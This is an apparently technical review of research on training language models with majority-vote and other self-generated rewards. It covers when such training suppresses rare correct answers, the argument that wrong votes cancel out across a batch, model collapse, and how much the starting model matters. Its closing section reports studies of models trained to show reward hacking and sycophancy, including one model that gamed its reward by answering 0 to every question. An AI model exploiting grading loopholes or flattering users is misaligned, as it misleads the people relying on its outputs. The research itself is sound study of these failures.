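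For Llama on MATH-500, the share of correct answers among samples fell from 41.1% while flips were frequent to 3.3% after the flip rate collapsed. The period of frequent flips lasted roughly the first third of training on MATH-500 and ended sooner on the harder AIME problems. Lin and colleagues also report that the flip rate fell before test accuracy did, so it can serve as an early warning.

However, a falling flip rate is an ambiguous warning. It shows that a vote is settling, and votes also settle on correct answers. The order of events doesn't establish a cause either. The paper's remedy, which intervenes while flips are frequent, provides better support. With it, the share of MATH-500 questions on which Llama's performance declined fell from 60.2% to 28.0%.

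### Checking the figures

The ratio of 31 to 1 is less informative than it looks. A question that rises from 20% to 90% doesn't count as Learned, because it started above 15%, while a question that falls from 75% to 54% counts as Degraded. The categories also overlap, since a question that falls from 90% to 65% meets the definitions of both Degraded and Stable Always Right. Because the starting point is an average over the first three checkpoints, anything the model learns very quickly looks like something it already knew. This may help explain how Qwen3-4B gained 36 points on MATH-500 with hardly any Learned questions.

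Most of the Degraded cases also come from one model. Lin and colleagues describe the 21.6% as a share of initially solvable questions, but their separate results fit a share of all questions. If it is a share of all questions, three models and 530 questions give 1,590 cases, of which roughly 340 were Degraded. Llama on MATH-500 accounts for about 269 of them.

The loose definitions can't explain the Llama result. Only about 0.4% of Llama's MATH-500 questions started in the middle range and held steady or improved, so few gains could have gone uncounted. The falls were also large, averaging 63 points among Degraded questions.

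The rise in average accuracy that Lin and colleagues report, from 43.9% to 52.1%, is inconsistent with their results for each category of question. They say the model became more reliable on questions it could already solve, which hid the losses elsewhere. That can happen in principle, as the example of the ten questions showed, but for Llama on MATH-500 only the Learned questions improved, and they were 0.2% of the total. Weighting each category's average change by its size gives an overall fall of about 36 points. The same calculation for Qwen2.5-7B gives a fall of about 9 points, against a reported rise of 3.8.

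The accuracy scores and the question categories must therefore come from different checkpoints or different ways of sampling, but Lin and colleagues don't specify which. The accuracy scores may come from earlier in training, since they describe accuracy dropping after wrong answers take over. Until someone resolves the mismatch, the 53.8% figure is a poor guide to how much damage a typical run does.

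A separate experiment suggests much less harm. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels* also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500 with the plain vote, and accuracy rose from 40.3% to 57.4%. The second score comes from the final checkpoint, so it wasn't selected for being high. The trained model also still solved about 90% of the questions that its first vote had got right, though this result apparently comes from the paper's own modified method. In the run by Lin and colleagues, accuracy fell on nearly all the comparable questions.

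Training length may explain some of the difference. Lin and colleagues trained the model on about 1,900 batches of questions, compared with about 600 in the other study. Yang and colleagues also found that a model training on its own votes did well at first but deteriorated late in training. By the end, its MATH-500 accuracy was about 22 points below that of the same model trained with their method.

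The Degraded questions also don't fit the theory. The correct answer began with at least half the samples on each of these questions, and its share fell by an average of 63 points, so its average starting share was at least 63%. Under the two-answer equation, training should have made those answers stronger. An answer at 63% loses a 64-sample vote to a single rival only about 2% of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Updates on other questions may have changed weights that these questions also depended on, or the run may have become unstable. Lin and colleagues used no KL penalty to hold the model near its starting point. If the result is right, voting can destroy even common correct answers, which is worse than this view claims but isn't direct evidence about rare ones.

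The questions that started below 15% test this view more directly. Llama had about 183 of these on MATH-500, of which one became Learned, and Qwen2.5-7B had about 104, of which three did. Rare correct answers almost never became common, as the view predicts. But without a run on the same questions with gold rewards, we can't tell how many of those answers the models could have learned.

### Which rewards are wrong

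A vote reward can go to an incorrect response (a *false positive*) or be withheld from a correct one (a *false negative*). *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted both kinds of error by checking every reward in several training runs against the known answers. The table shows two of these runs, on the same 370 questions from MATH-500.

| Responses over the whole run | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
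|---|---|---|
| Correct and rewarded | 56,183 | 69,295 |
| Incorrect but rewarded (false positive) | 4,363 | 27,737 |
| Incorrect and not rewarded | 30,498 | 20,284 |
| Correct but not rewarded (false negative) | 1,116 | 1,084 |
| Share of rewards that were right | 94.05% | 75.66% |

Further training did not improve the labels for the Qwen model. Rewards were correct 94.67% of the time in the first 15 updates and 94.21% in the last 15. In those last 15 updates, false positives made up 82% of the errors. For Llama, false positives made up 96% of the errors over the whole run, and the majority vote rewarded more than half of all incorrect responses.

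A majority vote directly silences a rare correct answer by giving it a false negative. Only about 2% of correct responses in either run received one, but this is weak evidence against the view because the figure counts responses, and a rare answer accounts for few of them. If 29 of 32 samples share a mistake and three are correct, the vote produces 29 false positives and three false negatives while suppressing the only correct answer the model has. A false positive also takes probability from correct answers that were never sampled. The audit therefore shows that the vote does its damage mostly by promoting wrong answers, and only a little by penalizing correct ones.

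Shen and colleagues also tested directly whether correct answers stay accessible, by counting the problems a model answers correctly at least once in 32 tries (pass@32). They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 40 problems from the AMC 2023 competition. With majority-vote rewards, single-sample accuracy rose from 46% to 56%, but the pass@32 count fell from 36 problems to 31. With gold rewards, the count rose to 37. This is probably the clearest evidence for the view, because the same model showed no such drop when the rewards were correct, but the difference is only a few problems in one run.

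The gap was larger for Llama-3.1-8B on the same 40 problems. At least one of 32 samples was correct on 20 problems after training on votes, and on 38 after training on gold rewards. Part of that gap may be problems that the model learned to solve from gold rewards, rather than problems it could no longer solve after training on votes.

Voting evidently doesn't always narrow what a model can produce. After training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B could solve 344 of the 370 MATH-500 questions within 32 tries, up from 330 and almost the same as with gold rewards. Formatting probably helped, since a third of the original model's responses contained no readable answer, compared with 2% after training.

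One example from Shen and colleagues asks for the smallest integer *x* for which √(*x* − 1)/(*x* − 2) is defined. The answer is 1, but the model often gives 3. After training on majority votes, it gave 3 in all 32 samples. In a parallel run, a separately trained checker rejected 3 and rewarded the less common answer, 1, at three points in training, and the model ended with 24 correct samples out of 32. The example shows that voting can suppress a recoverable correct answer, but Shen and colleagues chose it because the contrast was so large, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

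### From mathematics to facts

Nearly all this evidence comes from mathematics, and from open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The main exception is the GPQA science benchmark. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels* reports training five models on it with the plain vote, which changed their scores by −0.8 to +2.6 points. GPQA tests reasoning as well as specialist knowledge, so it is a weak test of whether models retain obscure facts, such as the opening year of a small-town bridge. An average score also wouldn't reveal losses on individual questions.

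The two-answer equation should also apply to factual questions, because it uses only the probabilities of the answers. If a model outputs 1931 more often than 1913, voting will favour 1931 whether the question is about a bridge or a maths problem. The experimental percentages are much less likely to apply, because they depend on how often a model's most common answer is wrong and on whether its wrong answers match. Both could be quite different for obscure facts.

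Majority errors about facts may also be harder to correct than errors in reasoning. The models in that study sometimes solved problems that their first votes had got wrong, and the paper suggests that they transferred reasoning from related problems. Practice on one equation can help with another, but learning when one bridge opened barely helps a model work out when another did. If so, training on other questions would do little to correct a wrong majority answer about an isolated fact.

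Qwen3-4B had a good result because it already knew the answers to its training questions well, so the result doesn't show that the problem will disappear as models improve. Even a very capable model recalls some obscure facts in only a minority of its samples, and on those it may be in much the same position as Llama was on MATH-500.

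## The case that wrong votes mostly cancel out

When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on votes, its majority@64 on MATH-500 rose from 66.4% to 85.2%, so many questions with a wrong majority must have gained a correct one. The two-answer equation predicts instead that a wrong majority will only grow, because it ignores any effect of one question on another. To explain the improvement, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the wrong votes in a batch (the questions that the algorithm combines into one update) do little harm unless many of them push the model in the same direction.

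### One question among many

Each response has a *gradient*, the combination of small weight changes that would raise its probability fastest. GRPO multiplies each response's gradient by its advantage and adds up the results for all the samples of a question. If we call this total gᵢ for the i-th question, the update for a batch of B questions is

G = g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B

All B terms change the same set of weights, so they all affect the model's answer to the bridge question. Wilson and colleagues found that in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along a question's own gradient changed the model's output on that question only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a step along another question's gradient. In batches of 64 or 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for 0.09% to 0.38% of the change in the model's output on that question in two Qwen3 models. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the figure was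 0.83% in batches of 64.

These percentages understate the influence because the measure behind them grows with the square of the change. When the step was one-tenth the size, the measure fell about a hundredfold. Taking the square root turns 0.83% into about 9%, which is still small compared with the influence of the rest of the batch.

The first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base included 76 questions on which the majority answer was wrong. Wilson and colleagues calculated that a small step along the vote-based update would still make correct answers more likely on 82% of them. Nearly all of the help came from other questions, which contributed 0.075 to the alignment between the update and the direction the correct label would have given, compared with 0.007 from the question's own mislabelled samples.

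### Shrinkage and misdirection

Wilson and colleagues split the vote-based update into a part that lies along the gold update and a part at right angles to it:

G_vote = (1 − β) · G_gold + E⊥

The *shrinkage*, β, is the fraction of the gold update that is lost under voting. If β is 0.1, the model moves 90% as far in the gold direction, much as it would with a slightly lower learning rate. The *misdirection*, R⊥, is the length of E⊥ divided by the length of the gold update. Misdirection is the more serious problem because it moves the model in a direction that correct labels would not.

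Misdirection depends on how the errors add up. Suppose each of 100 questions contributes an error of length 1, and the errors point in unrelated directions. They partly cancel, and their sum has a length of about √100 = 10, just as someone who takes 100 steps in random directions typically ends up about 10 steps from the start. With 400 questions, the sum has a length of about 20. Now suppose each question also contributes a signal of length 0.15 in a direction that all the questions share. These signals add up in full, to 15 from 100 questions and 60 from 400. Quadrupling the batch therefore doubles the total error but quadruples the shared signal.

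The paper's Proposition 2 turns this into a general result. If the errors are unrelated, misdirection vanishes in a large enough batch, however many labels are wrong. If the errors share a direction, some misdirection remains at any batch size. In symbols,

R⊥² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

Here ε is the share of questions with a wrong majority, and s_e and s_g are the typical lengths of the errors and of the gold gradients. ρ_e measures how closely the errors on different questions agree in direction, with 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical directions, and ρ_g measures the same for the gold gradients. When ρ_e is zero, the top of the fraction stays at 1 while the bottom grows with B, so R⊥ shrinks. When ρ_e is above zero, both grow, and R⊥ levels off at ε(s_e/s_g)√(ρ_e/ρ_g).

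For example, suppose that 30% of questions have a wrong majority and that errors and gold gradients are equally long. A shared push of 0.15 per question gives a ρ_g of 0.0225, close to the value Wilson and colleagues measured in Qwen3-4B-Base on questions with a correct majority. In the last two columns, the errors agree as much as the gold gradients do.

| Questions in the batch | Length of gold update | Sum of unrelated errors | Misdirection | Sum of shared errors | Misdirection |
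|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.51 | 1.6 | 0.52 |
| 64 | 12.4 | 4.4 | 0.35 | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| 256 | 41.5 | 8.8 | 0.21 | 14.4 | 0.35 |
| 2,048 | 310 | 24.8 | 0.08 | 95.4 | 0.31 |

In a batch of eight questions, it hardly matters whether the errors are shared, because the shared signal is still smaller than the question-specific part of the gradients. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared signal becomes the larger of the two at between 37 and 66 questions, depending on the model.

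### How closely the two updates agree

Wilson and colleagues compared real updates by scoring the same responses with both rewards, on five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured agreement by the *cosine*, which is 1 for two updates in the same direction, 0 for updates at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Even two gold updates from different questions have a cosine well below 1, because most of each gradient is specific to its question, so the comparison needs a correction for this noise.

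They split the questions into two halves and calculated three cosines across the halves: X between a vote update and a gold update, Y between two gold updates, and Z between two vote updates. The corrected cosine is X/√(YZ). For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, X, Y and Z were 0.834, 0.842 and 0.831, so the corrected cosine was just under 1.

| Model | Gold against gold | Vote against gold | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
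|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

Estimates above 1 are due to sampling error. The agreement is impressive, but the Llama results are less precise than the Qwen ones. A true cosine of 0.921, the low end of the interval for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, would mean an angle of about 23 degrees between the two updates.

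The errors also behaved as they would have to for wrong votes to cancel out. In Qwen3-4B-Base, gold gradients from different questions had an average cosine of 0.022 where the majority was correct and 0.007 where it was wrong. For the vote's errors, the average was 0.0004 or less, about what a random reward produced. As the batch grew, the sum of the errors grew roughly with the square root of the batch size, while the gold signal came closer to growing in proportion to it. This happened even though the most common answer was correct on only 34% of the questions in the first training step.

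The main comparison leaves out questions on which all 16 samples were correct or all were wrong, because the gold reward produces no update on them. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this excluded 92 of the 256 questions. The omission matters for rare knowledge because a correct answer with a probability of 1% is missing from 16 samples about 85% of the time. Many questions about obscure facts would therefore be excluded, even though the vote still rewards the leading wrong answer on them. When Wilson and colleagues put the excluded questions back, the corrected cosine was 0.985, with an interval that still included 1, but misdirection within the batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The extra votes added a lot of sideways movement, but in no consistent direction.

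### The same error rate with different errors

The clearest test of the argument keeps the number of errors fixed and changes only their pattern. Wilson and colleagues flipped some of the gold rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base from 1 to 0 or 0 to 1. In one version they chose the flips at random. In the other they flipped the rewards of the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, which favours short responses on every question.

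| Approximate share of rewards flipped | Corrected cosine, random flips | Corrected cosine, shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

Random flips in the reward only shrink the update. At a flip rate of 20%, a correct response gets an average reward of 0.8 and an incorrect one 0.2, so the gap between them falls from 1 to 0.6 but still favours the correct response. Flips that follow a shared rule train the model to write less, and at the highest flip rate the update points slightly away from the gold direction.

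On the same responses, the majority vote disagreed with the gold reward only 7.5% of the time, and its corrected cosine was 0.997. Rewarding the answer of one randomly chosen sample gave a corrected cosine of 0.961. On average, this is the same as rewarding each answer in proportion to its share of the samples, as *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* does. This proportional reward favours common answers on every question, and that bias doesn't cancel out.

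Confidence rewards did worse on some models. Intuitor, the self-certainty method of Zhao and colleagues, had a corrected cosine of 0.94 to 0.97 on the Qwen models after an adjustment for response length, but only 0.76 to 0.79 on the two Llama models. The case for cancellation therefore applies much more to majority votes than to self-generated rewards in general.

Full training runs with faulty checkers also support this. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems and planted errors in the program that marked the answers. Random errors slowed learning but barely changed the final result. When the program also accepted any response containing the word "python", the model learned to write code-like text with an invented output, and accuracy collapsed. When the accepted word was "Certainly" instead, the model mostly kept its correct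 reasoning, and accuracy levelled off below what normal training achieved.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of reward errors and also conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. But they report a result that the theory doesn't predict. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips, whereas Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. Wilson and colleagues had found that random flips left the initial update direction intact in the instruction-tuned version of that Llama model, so a good initial direction evidently doesn't guarantee successful training.

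### From one update to a training run

Wilson and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with votes and once with gold rewards, using the same questions in the same order. They tested both models on MATH-500, which overlaps very little with the training data. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of the benchmark's 134 hardest problems. After 20 steps of training on votes, it was correct on 13 of those 66 (19.7%), compared with the 7.3% that would change through sampling luck alone. Of the 68 problems where the majority answer was correct before training, only 3 changed from correct to wrong, fewer than sampling luck would produce.

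The model never trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from votes on other questions. This is strong evidence that voting can do more than reinforce existing mistakes, although 53 of the 66 wrong majority answers stayed wrong.

Gold rewards still produced a better model. On all of MATH-500, majority@64 rose from 0.747 to 0.772 with votes and to 0.845 with gold rewards. Training with votes produced about nine-tenths of the gold run's gain in single-sample accuracy but only about a quarter of its gain in majority@64, so the model mostly learned to give in one try the answer it would already have reached by voting. Pass@64 on the hardest problems at step 10 was 0.862 with votes and 0.855 with gold rewards, so there was no sign that rare correct answers had become harder to find.

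Larger batches don't seem to fix the problem, because a run with 512 questions per step instead of 256 did not close the gap. This may be partly because errors build up from step to step. Over nine steps, the total error grew slightly faster than a random walk would, which means that the errors of successive steps tended slightly in the same direction.

The runs also lasted only 26 steps, and the main results come from step 20. Wilson and colleagues say that the vote-trained model's entropy rose sharply after step 15, but they don't analyse the change. In longer training, *Don't Peek at the Answer* found that starting from the stronger Qwen3-14B-Base prevented an immediate collapse but not a late decline. Such a decline can lead to the same result as in the model that ended up answering "1" to nearly everything. Its answers nearly all shared the same errors, so the errors could no longer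 cancel.

Some of the shared signal was probably about formatting. At the start of the gold run, a third of the responses contained no readable answer, and by the eighth step this had fallen to 16%. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B entirely on wrong answers worked about as well as rewarding it just for putting its answer in a box. Better formatting helps with every maths problem, but it doesn't teach a model when a bridge opened. Cancellation could therefore stop a wrong vote from making 1913 less likely without making it any more likely.

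Because a model uses the same weights for every question, training on some questions can also harm its answers to others. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning reduced the variety of a model's answers even on training questions it had not solved. A gold reward produces no direct update from a question with no correct samples, so this narrowing presumably came from updates on other questions. A rare correct answer could become less accessible in the same way, even if the vote's errors cancelled perfectly.

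Wilson and colleagues say their argument should fail on subjects with widespread misconceptions, where many questions have related wrong answers. They say it should also fail when training repeats the same questions until errors accumulate.

### Fresh questions and repeated ones

The second situation closely resembles the training by Lin and colleagues, in which more than half of Llama's MATH-500 questions got markedly worse. Their set-up differed from that of Wilson and colleagues in almost every respect that matters to the cancellation argument:

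| | Wilson and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Available training questions | 29,000 | 30 to 500 |
| Questions per step | 256 | 8 |
| Questions per weight update | 128 | apparently 1 |
| Visits to each question | at most one | 30, or 60 on AIME |
| Steps | 26 | about 1,900 on MATH-500 |
| Questions used to measure the effect | mostly new ones | the training questions |

A question has far more influence on its own answer in a batch of eight than in a larger batch. Wilson and colleagues measured this for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model that lost most in the experiments by Lin and colleagues. In a batch of eight, a question's own gradient accounted for 30% of the change in its output. On an ordinary scale, this is about 55%, compared with 9% in a batch of 64. Lin and colleagues also list a "mini-batch" of one. If that number counts questions, as it does in the table by Wilson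 and colleagues, each weight update used a single question, so nothing could cancel within it.

Errors might still cancel over successive updates, but this is less likely when the same errors repeat. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested tolerance to noise by drawing new random errors each time a question came up, so a later update could offset an earlier mistake. Majority voting, however, tends to repeat the same mistake each time it sees a question.

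The two sets of results also conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different questions. He and colleagues observed both outcomes in a single run. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 32 questions chosen because the majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, the vote no longer chose the correct answer to any of them, yet the model's accuracy on two other sets of competition problems had improved. Voting can therefore entrench wrong answers on the training questions while improving accuracy on other questions.

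But another experiment by He and colleagues counts against repetition as the main cause of damage. They trained the same model for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 questions, always with 32 questions per step. The model stayed stable on the sets of 32 and 128 questions and collapsed on every set of 512 or more. Each question came up 600 times in the smallest set and only about once in the largest, so if repetition were the main danger, the smallest set should have done worst. He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally, while a large set changes it more broadly. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared signal takes over in this model at a batch of 43 questions. The batches here had only 32, so fresh questions may not have been enough for the errors to cancel.

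*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar pattern. The plain vote improved all five models on the 500 questions of MATH-500. On the 1,351 maths questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, two models improved, two got worse (one fell from 39.5% to 10.9%) and the fifth collapsed. The multiple-choice format may be part of the cause, since a model that tends to choose one letter would make the same error on many questions.

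Zhu and Kang's experiment falls between the two set-ups. They trained a model on 12,769 varied questions, in batches of 64, for three passes. The wrong labels were the model's own earlier mistakes. Compared with clean labels, accuracy was 1.5% lower when a tenth of the labels were wrong and 9.8% lower when all of them were. With all labels wrong, pass@k was up to 6.1% below that of the untrained model. The small loss with a tenth of the labels wrong is roughly what we would expect if errors mostly cancelled out, but varied questions clearly didn't make wrong labels harmless. The experiment isn't a clean test of voting, because the labels stayed fixed as the model trained. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from a frozen copy of the starting model gave only 63% of the gold step, against 98% for votes by the current model.

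Another explanation is that some models are more vulnerable. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the same small, repeated sets as Llama, and it lost almost nothing, so repetition and small batches can't be enough on their own to cause the loss. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on as few as eight problems with correct labels. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept improving for about 300 steps, whereas Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached nearly its highest training reward after 55 steps and gained much less on new problems. When half or more of the labels were wrong, Llama's results on new problems got worse but its training reward hardly changed, which suggests that it was memorising the wrong labels. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between the models mainly to how much relevant material was in their pretraining data.

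The difference between fresh and repeated questions is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation of the conflict. Batch size, repetition, length of training and choice of model all changed together, and none of these studies separates their effects while tracking individual questions. A direct test would train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on votes in batches of 8 and of 256, using each batch size both on MATH-500 repeatedly and on a large pool that includes those 500 questions, with the same number of weight updates in each run. If large batches prevented losses on the 500 questions even when they were repeated, small batches would be the main cause. If the losses persisted with large batches, the cause would more likely be repetition or the model itself.

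## The case that the effect depends on what the model already believes

In experiments by Lin and colleagues, the same majority-vote reward badly damaged Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct but left Qwen3-4B almost unharmed. Some researchers consider this variation between models normal. They argue that rewarding agreement strengthens whatever is already stable in a model, good or bad, so we can't tell whether it will help until we know how the model answers before training.

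This *conditional view* shares most of its mathematics with the *silencing view*, that votes suppress rare correct answers, but differs on how general the damage is. It is further from the *cancellation view*, that a wrong vote on one question matters little because the rest of the batch outweighs it.

### The leading answer takes everything

He and colleagues prove that over repeated rounds of voting, the winning answer's probability approaches 100% and the probability of every other answer approaches zero. Responses that reach the winning answer in different ways keep their relative probabilities, so in theory the model retains its different ways of reaching that answer.

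The proof assumes that the same answer wins every round and that every update makes real progress. To check this, the researchers trained on four MATH-500 problems one at a time, with 1,024 samples per step. The leading answer never changed on any of the four. On one problem, its share of the samples rose from 6.6% to 99% in 50 steps.

Frequency-based self-rewards won't necessarily erase a low-probability answer, as long as it is more probable than any other answer and the method draws enough samples to detect a small lead.

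In a second experiment, He et al. replaced the vote with a confidence reward, the average log-probability of a response's tokens. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems, with 100 passes per problem, and tracked its default answer, the one it gives when it always picks the most probable next token. Training did not change whether the default answer was correct on 22 problems. Two problems went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the two that improved, the sample with the highest reward was usually correct even though the default answer was wrong. The default answer is therefore an imperfect guide to what training will strengthen.

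### Accuracy that rises too far, then falls too far

If the same answer won the vote in every round, a fully trained model would be right on exactly the questions where its leading answer was right at the start, so its accuracy could never exceed the starting model's majority@k for large k. But Zuo and colleagues had already found that training on votes could exceed that limit, and He and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B exceeded it by 17 points, even when the untrained model got 1,024 votes per question. On some questions, a correct answer must have replaced a wrong one that led at the start, as the cancellation view would predict.

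Longer training breaks the assumption in the opposite direction. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems, voting at first matched or beat gold rewards on three sets of competition problems. Then the model's accuracy fell while its answers kept growing more consistent. They tested five rewards, varying the sampling temperature, the number of samples, the KL penalty and the size of each update. Nearly all the settings eventually led to a decline, and even the most stable lasted only about 1,000 steps. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples per question and within 220 with 16, but it stayed stable for a full pass through the data with eight or fewer. This fits the earlier calculation that votes over more samples push the model harder. Adding a KL penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.

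The theorem doesn't explain such a collapse. If the leading answers never changed, every question with a correct one would stay correct, and accuracy could not fall to almost nothing. So "what the model already believes" has to include both the leading answer to each question and tendencies that many questions share, such as a preferred format or a default answer.

### A model that answered 0

Rahman and colleagues give a clear example of a shared tendency coming to dominate a model's answers. They trained several models to agree with the vote among their own samples, using only questions that the model had answered correctly in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, so it was capable of answering all of them. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it was giving 0 as its final answer to every question and receiving the full reward because all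 its samples agreed.

In one of their two examples, the model had to calculate how much sucrose to add to 100 g of water to make a solution of a given strength. It correctly worked out 68.4 g but gave 0 as its final answer. In the other, it had to find the maximum speed of a wheel slowed by friction, and it again derived the right expression before answering 0.

It is very unlikely that 0 was the model's leading answer to the sucrose question before training. More likely, 0 became a safe choice because it could win the vote on any question. The correct results still appeared in the reasoning, so training had not removed the knowledge, though someone reading only the final answers would have thought it had. Two examples can't show how often this happened. This kind of collapse would hide common answers as thoroughly as rare ones, so it isn't specifically a long-tail problem.

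### Predicting the outcome, and changing it

The conditional view is most useful if developers can tell in advance how a model will respond. He and colleagues propose the *model collapse step*, the training step at which the vote reward agrees with the gold reward on fewer than 1% of samples. A model reaches that point only when nearly all its samples give the same wrong answer, because any other wrong answer correctly gets no reward and so counts as agreement. They measured this step for seven models and compared it with how much each model gained from training on gold rewards.

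| Model | Steps before collapse | Gain from gold rewards on AIME 2024 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 34 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 17.1 |

The two measures rank the models identically, apart from one tie. The test needs no labels, and the version that used the fewest tokens took less than a fifth as many as training all seven models on gold rewards.

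Seven models from three families are a small sample, though, and the ranking isn't fully consistent. In the table, the maths-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapses before the general Qwen2.5-1.5B, but in another comparison by He and colleagues, the specialised model stayed stable while the general one reached complete agreement by step 180. The collapse step also describes the model as a whole, so a developer can't use it to identify which facts are at risk.

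Rahman and colleagues found that only the maths-specialised model made lasting gains from vote rewards, on both maths and science questions. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at maths while its vote reward rose. Training with self-certainty, the confidence reward used in Intuitor, collapsed in every setting they tried.

Comparisons between model families can't establish the cause, because the families differ in many ways. Rahman and colleagues therefore changed what a single model had learned before training it on votes. They started with the base version of Llama-3.2-3B and gave some copies about 52 billion extra tokens of mathematical text. They then fine-tuned the copies on 43,500 maths problems, using either full worked reasoning or only the final solutions.

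Only the copies that had learned from worked reasoning improved substantially when they later trained on votes. The extra mathematical text made those gains larger but was not enough by itself. This is the best evidence that the starting point matters, because the architecture and the reward stayed the same. Rahman and colleagues attribute the result to *reasoning faithfulness*, which is whether a response's reasoning actually supports its answer. But the preparation probably also made the leading answer correct more often, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. If faithfulness is the main cause, the result may not apply to isolated facts, such as the year a bridge opened, because a model can't work them out by reasoning.

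### What makes a small test set safe

He and colleagues recommend vote-based rewards for training on small test sets. They compared training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 with training on the set of 17,000, for 600 steps each. With the small set, accuracy on both AMC 2023 and AIME 2024 rose and then held steady. With the large set, it rose and then fell. Across three random seeds, training on 32 questions stayed stable, while training on 512 led to collapse. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model was about twice as large for the model trained on 512 questions as for the one trained on 32.

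"Safe" here means only that the model as a whole doesn't collapse. Its answers to the training questions can still be wrong. In their run on 32 questions with wrong leading answers, benchmark scores improved while the votes on those questions stayed wrong.

MATH-500, where Llama did badly in the experiments by Lin and colleagues, is close in size to the sets that always led to collapse. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Zuo and colleagues trained on the same 500 questions and reported large gains.

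### Stable and unstable flaws

The conditional view should apply to behaviour as well as to answers. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested this on 108 models, made by fine-tuning open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to show one of four flaws. They then applied seven kinds of *consistency training*, which encourages a model to behave similarly across samples, prompts or formats.

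None of the seven methods is a majority vote, and most don't reward frequency. The closest one draws three responses and trains the model on the one with the highest average log-probability. In others, the model revises its own draft, scores its own response, or keeps only the answers that stay the same when the format changes. Another uses a separate model to choose among responses. The last two train the model to respond the same way to a prompt with and without a misleading cue. The results are therefore evidence about rewarding consistency in general and apply to majority votes only by analogy.

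| Flaw | What the model does | Runs in which the flaw became less common |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Gives harmful answers on many topics after training on risky financial advice | 72% of 160 |
| Reward hacking | Exploits loopholes in tests and grading | 63% of 175 |
| Spurious correlation | Rates a restaurant review as positive because it mentions ambiance | 50% of 173 |
| Sycophancy | Confirms a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem | 25% of 174 |

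Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens brittle flaws and strengthens coherent ones. The reward-hacking models cheated in many ways, whereas the sycophantic ones followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise. When two models of different sizes responded to the same prompts, their outputs differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But a difference between two models only indirectly measures how stable a behaviour is within one of them.

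The same flaw could also respond differently in different models. Reward hacking increased in all ten runs on 70-billion-parameter models, by an average of 23 points. Sycophancy rose by about 20 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned version. This difference is compatible with the conditional view, since a flaw could be stable in one model and brittle in another. But unless researchers measure stability before training, they may be calling a flaw stable only because it increased.

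The two methods based on misleading cues reduced reward hacking most, by 55 and 49 points. However, the models then averaged only 28% and 26% on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge on which random guessing would average 25%. Part of the reduction may therefore reflect a general loss of ability.

### When picking the best response makes a flaw worse

Africa and Mani also prove that keeping the highest-scoring of several responses makes a flaw more common if higher-scoring responses are more likely to show it, and less common if they are less likely to show it. In the first case, drawing more responses makes the flaw even more common.

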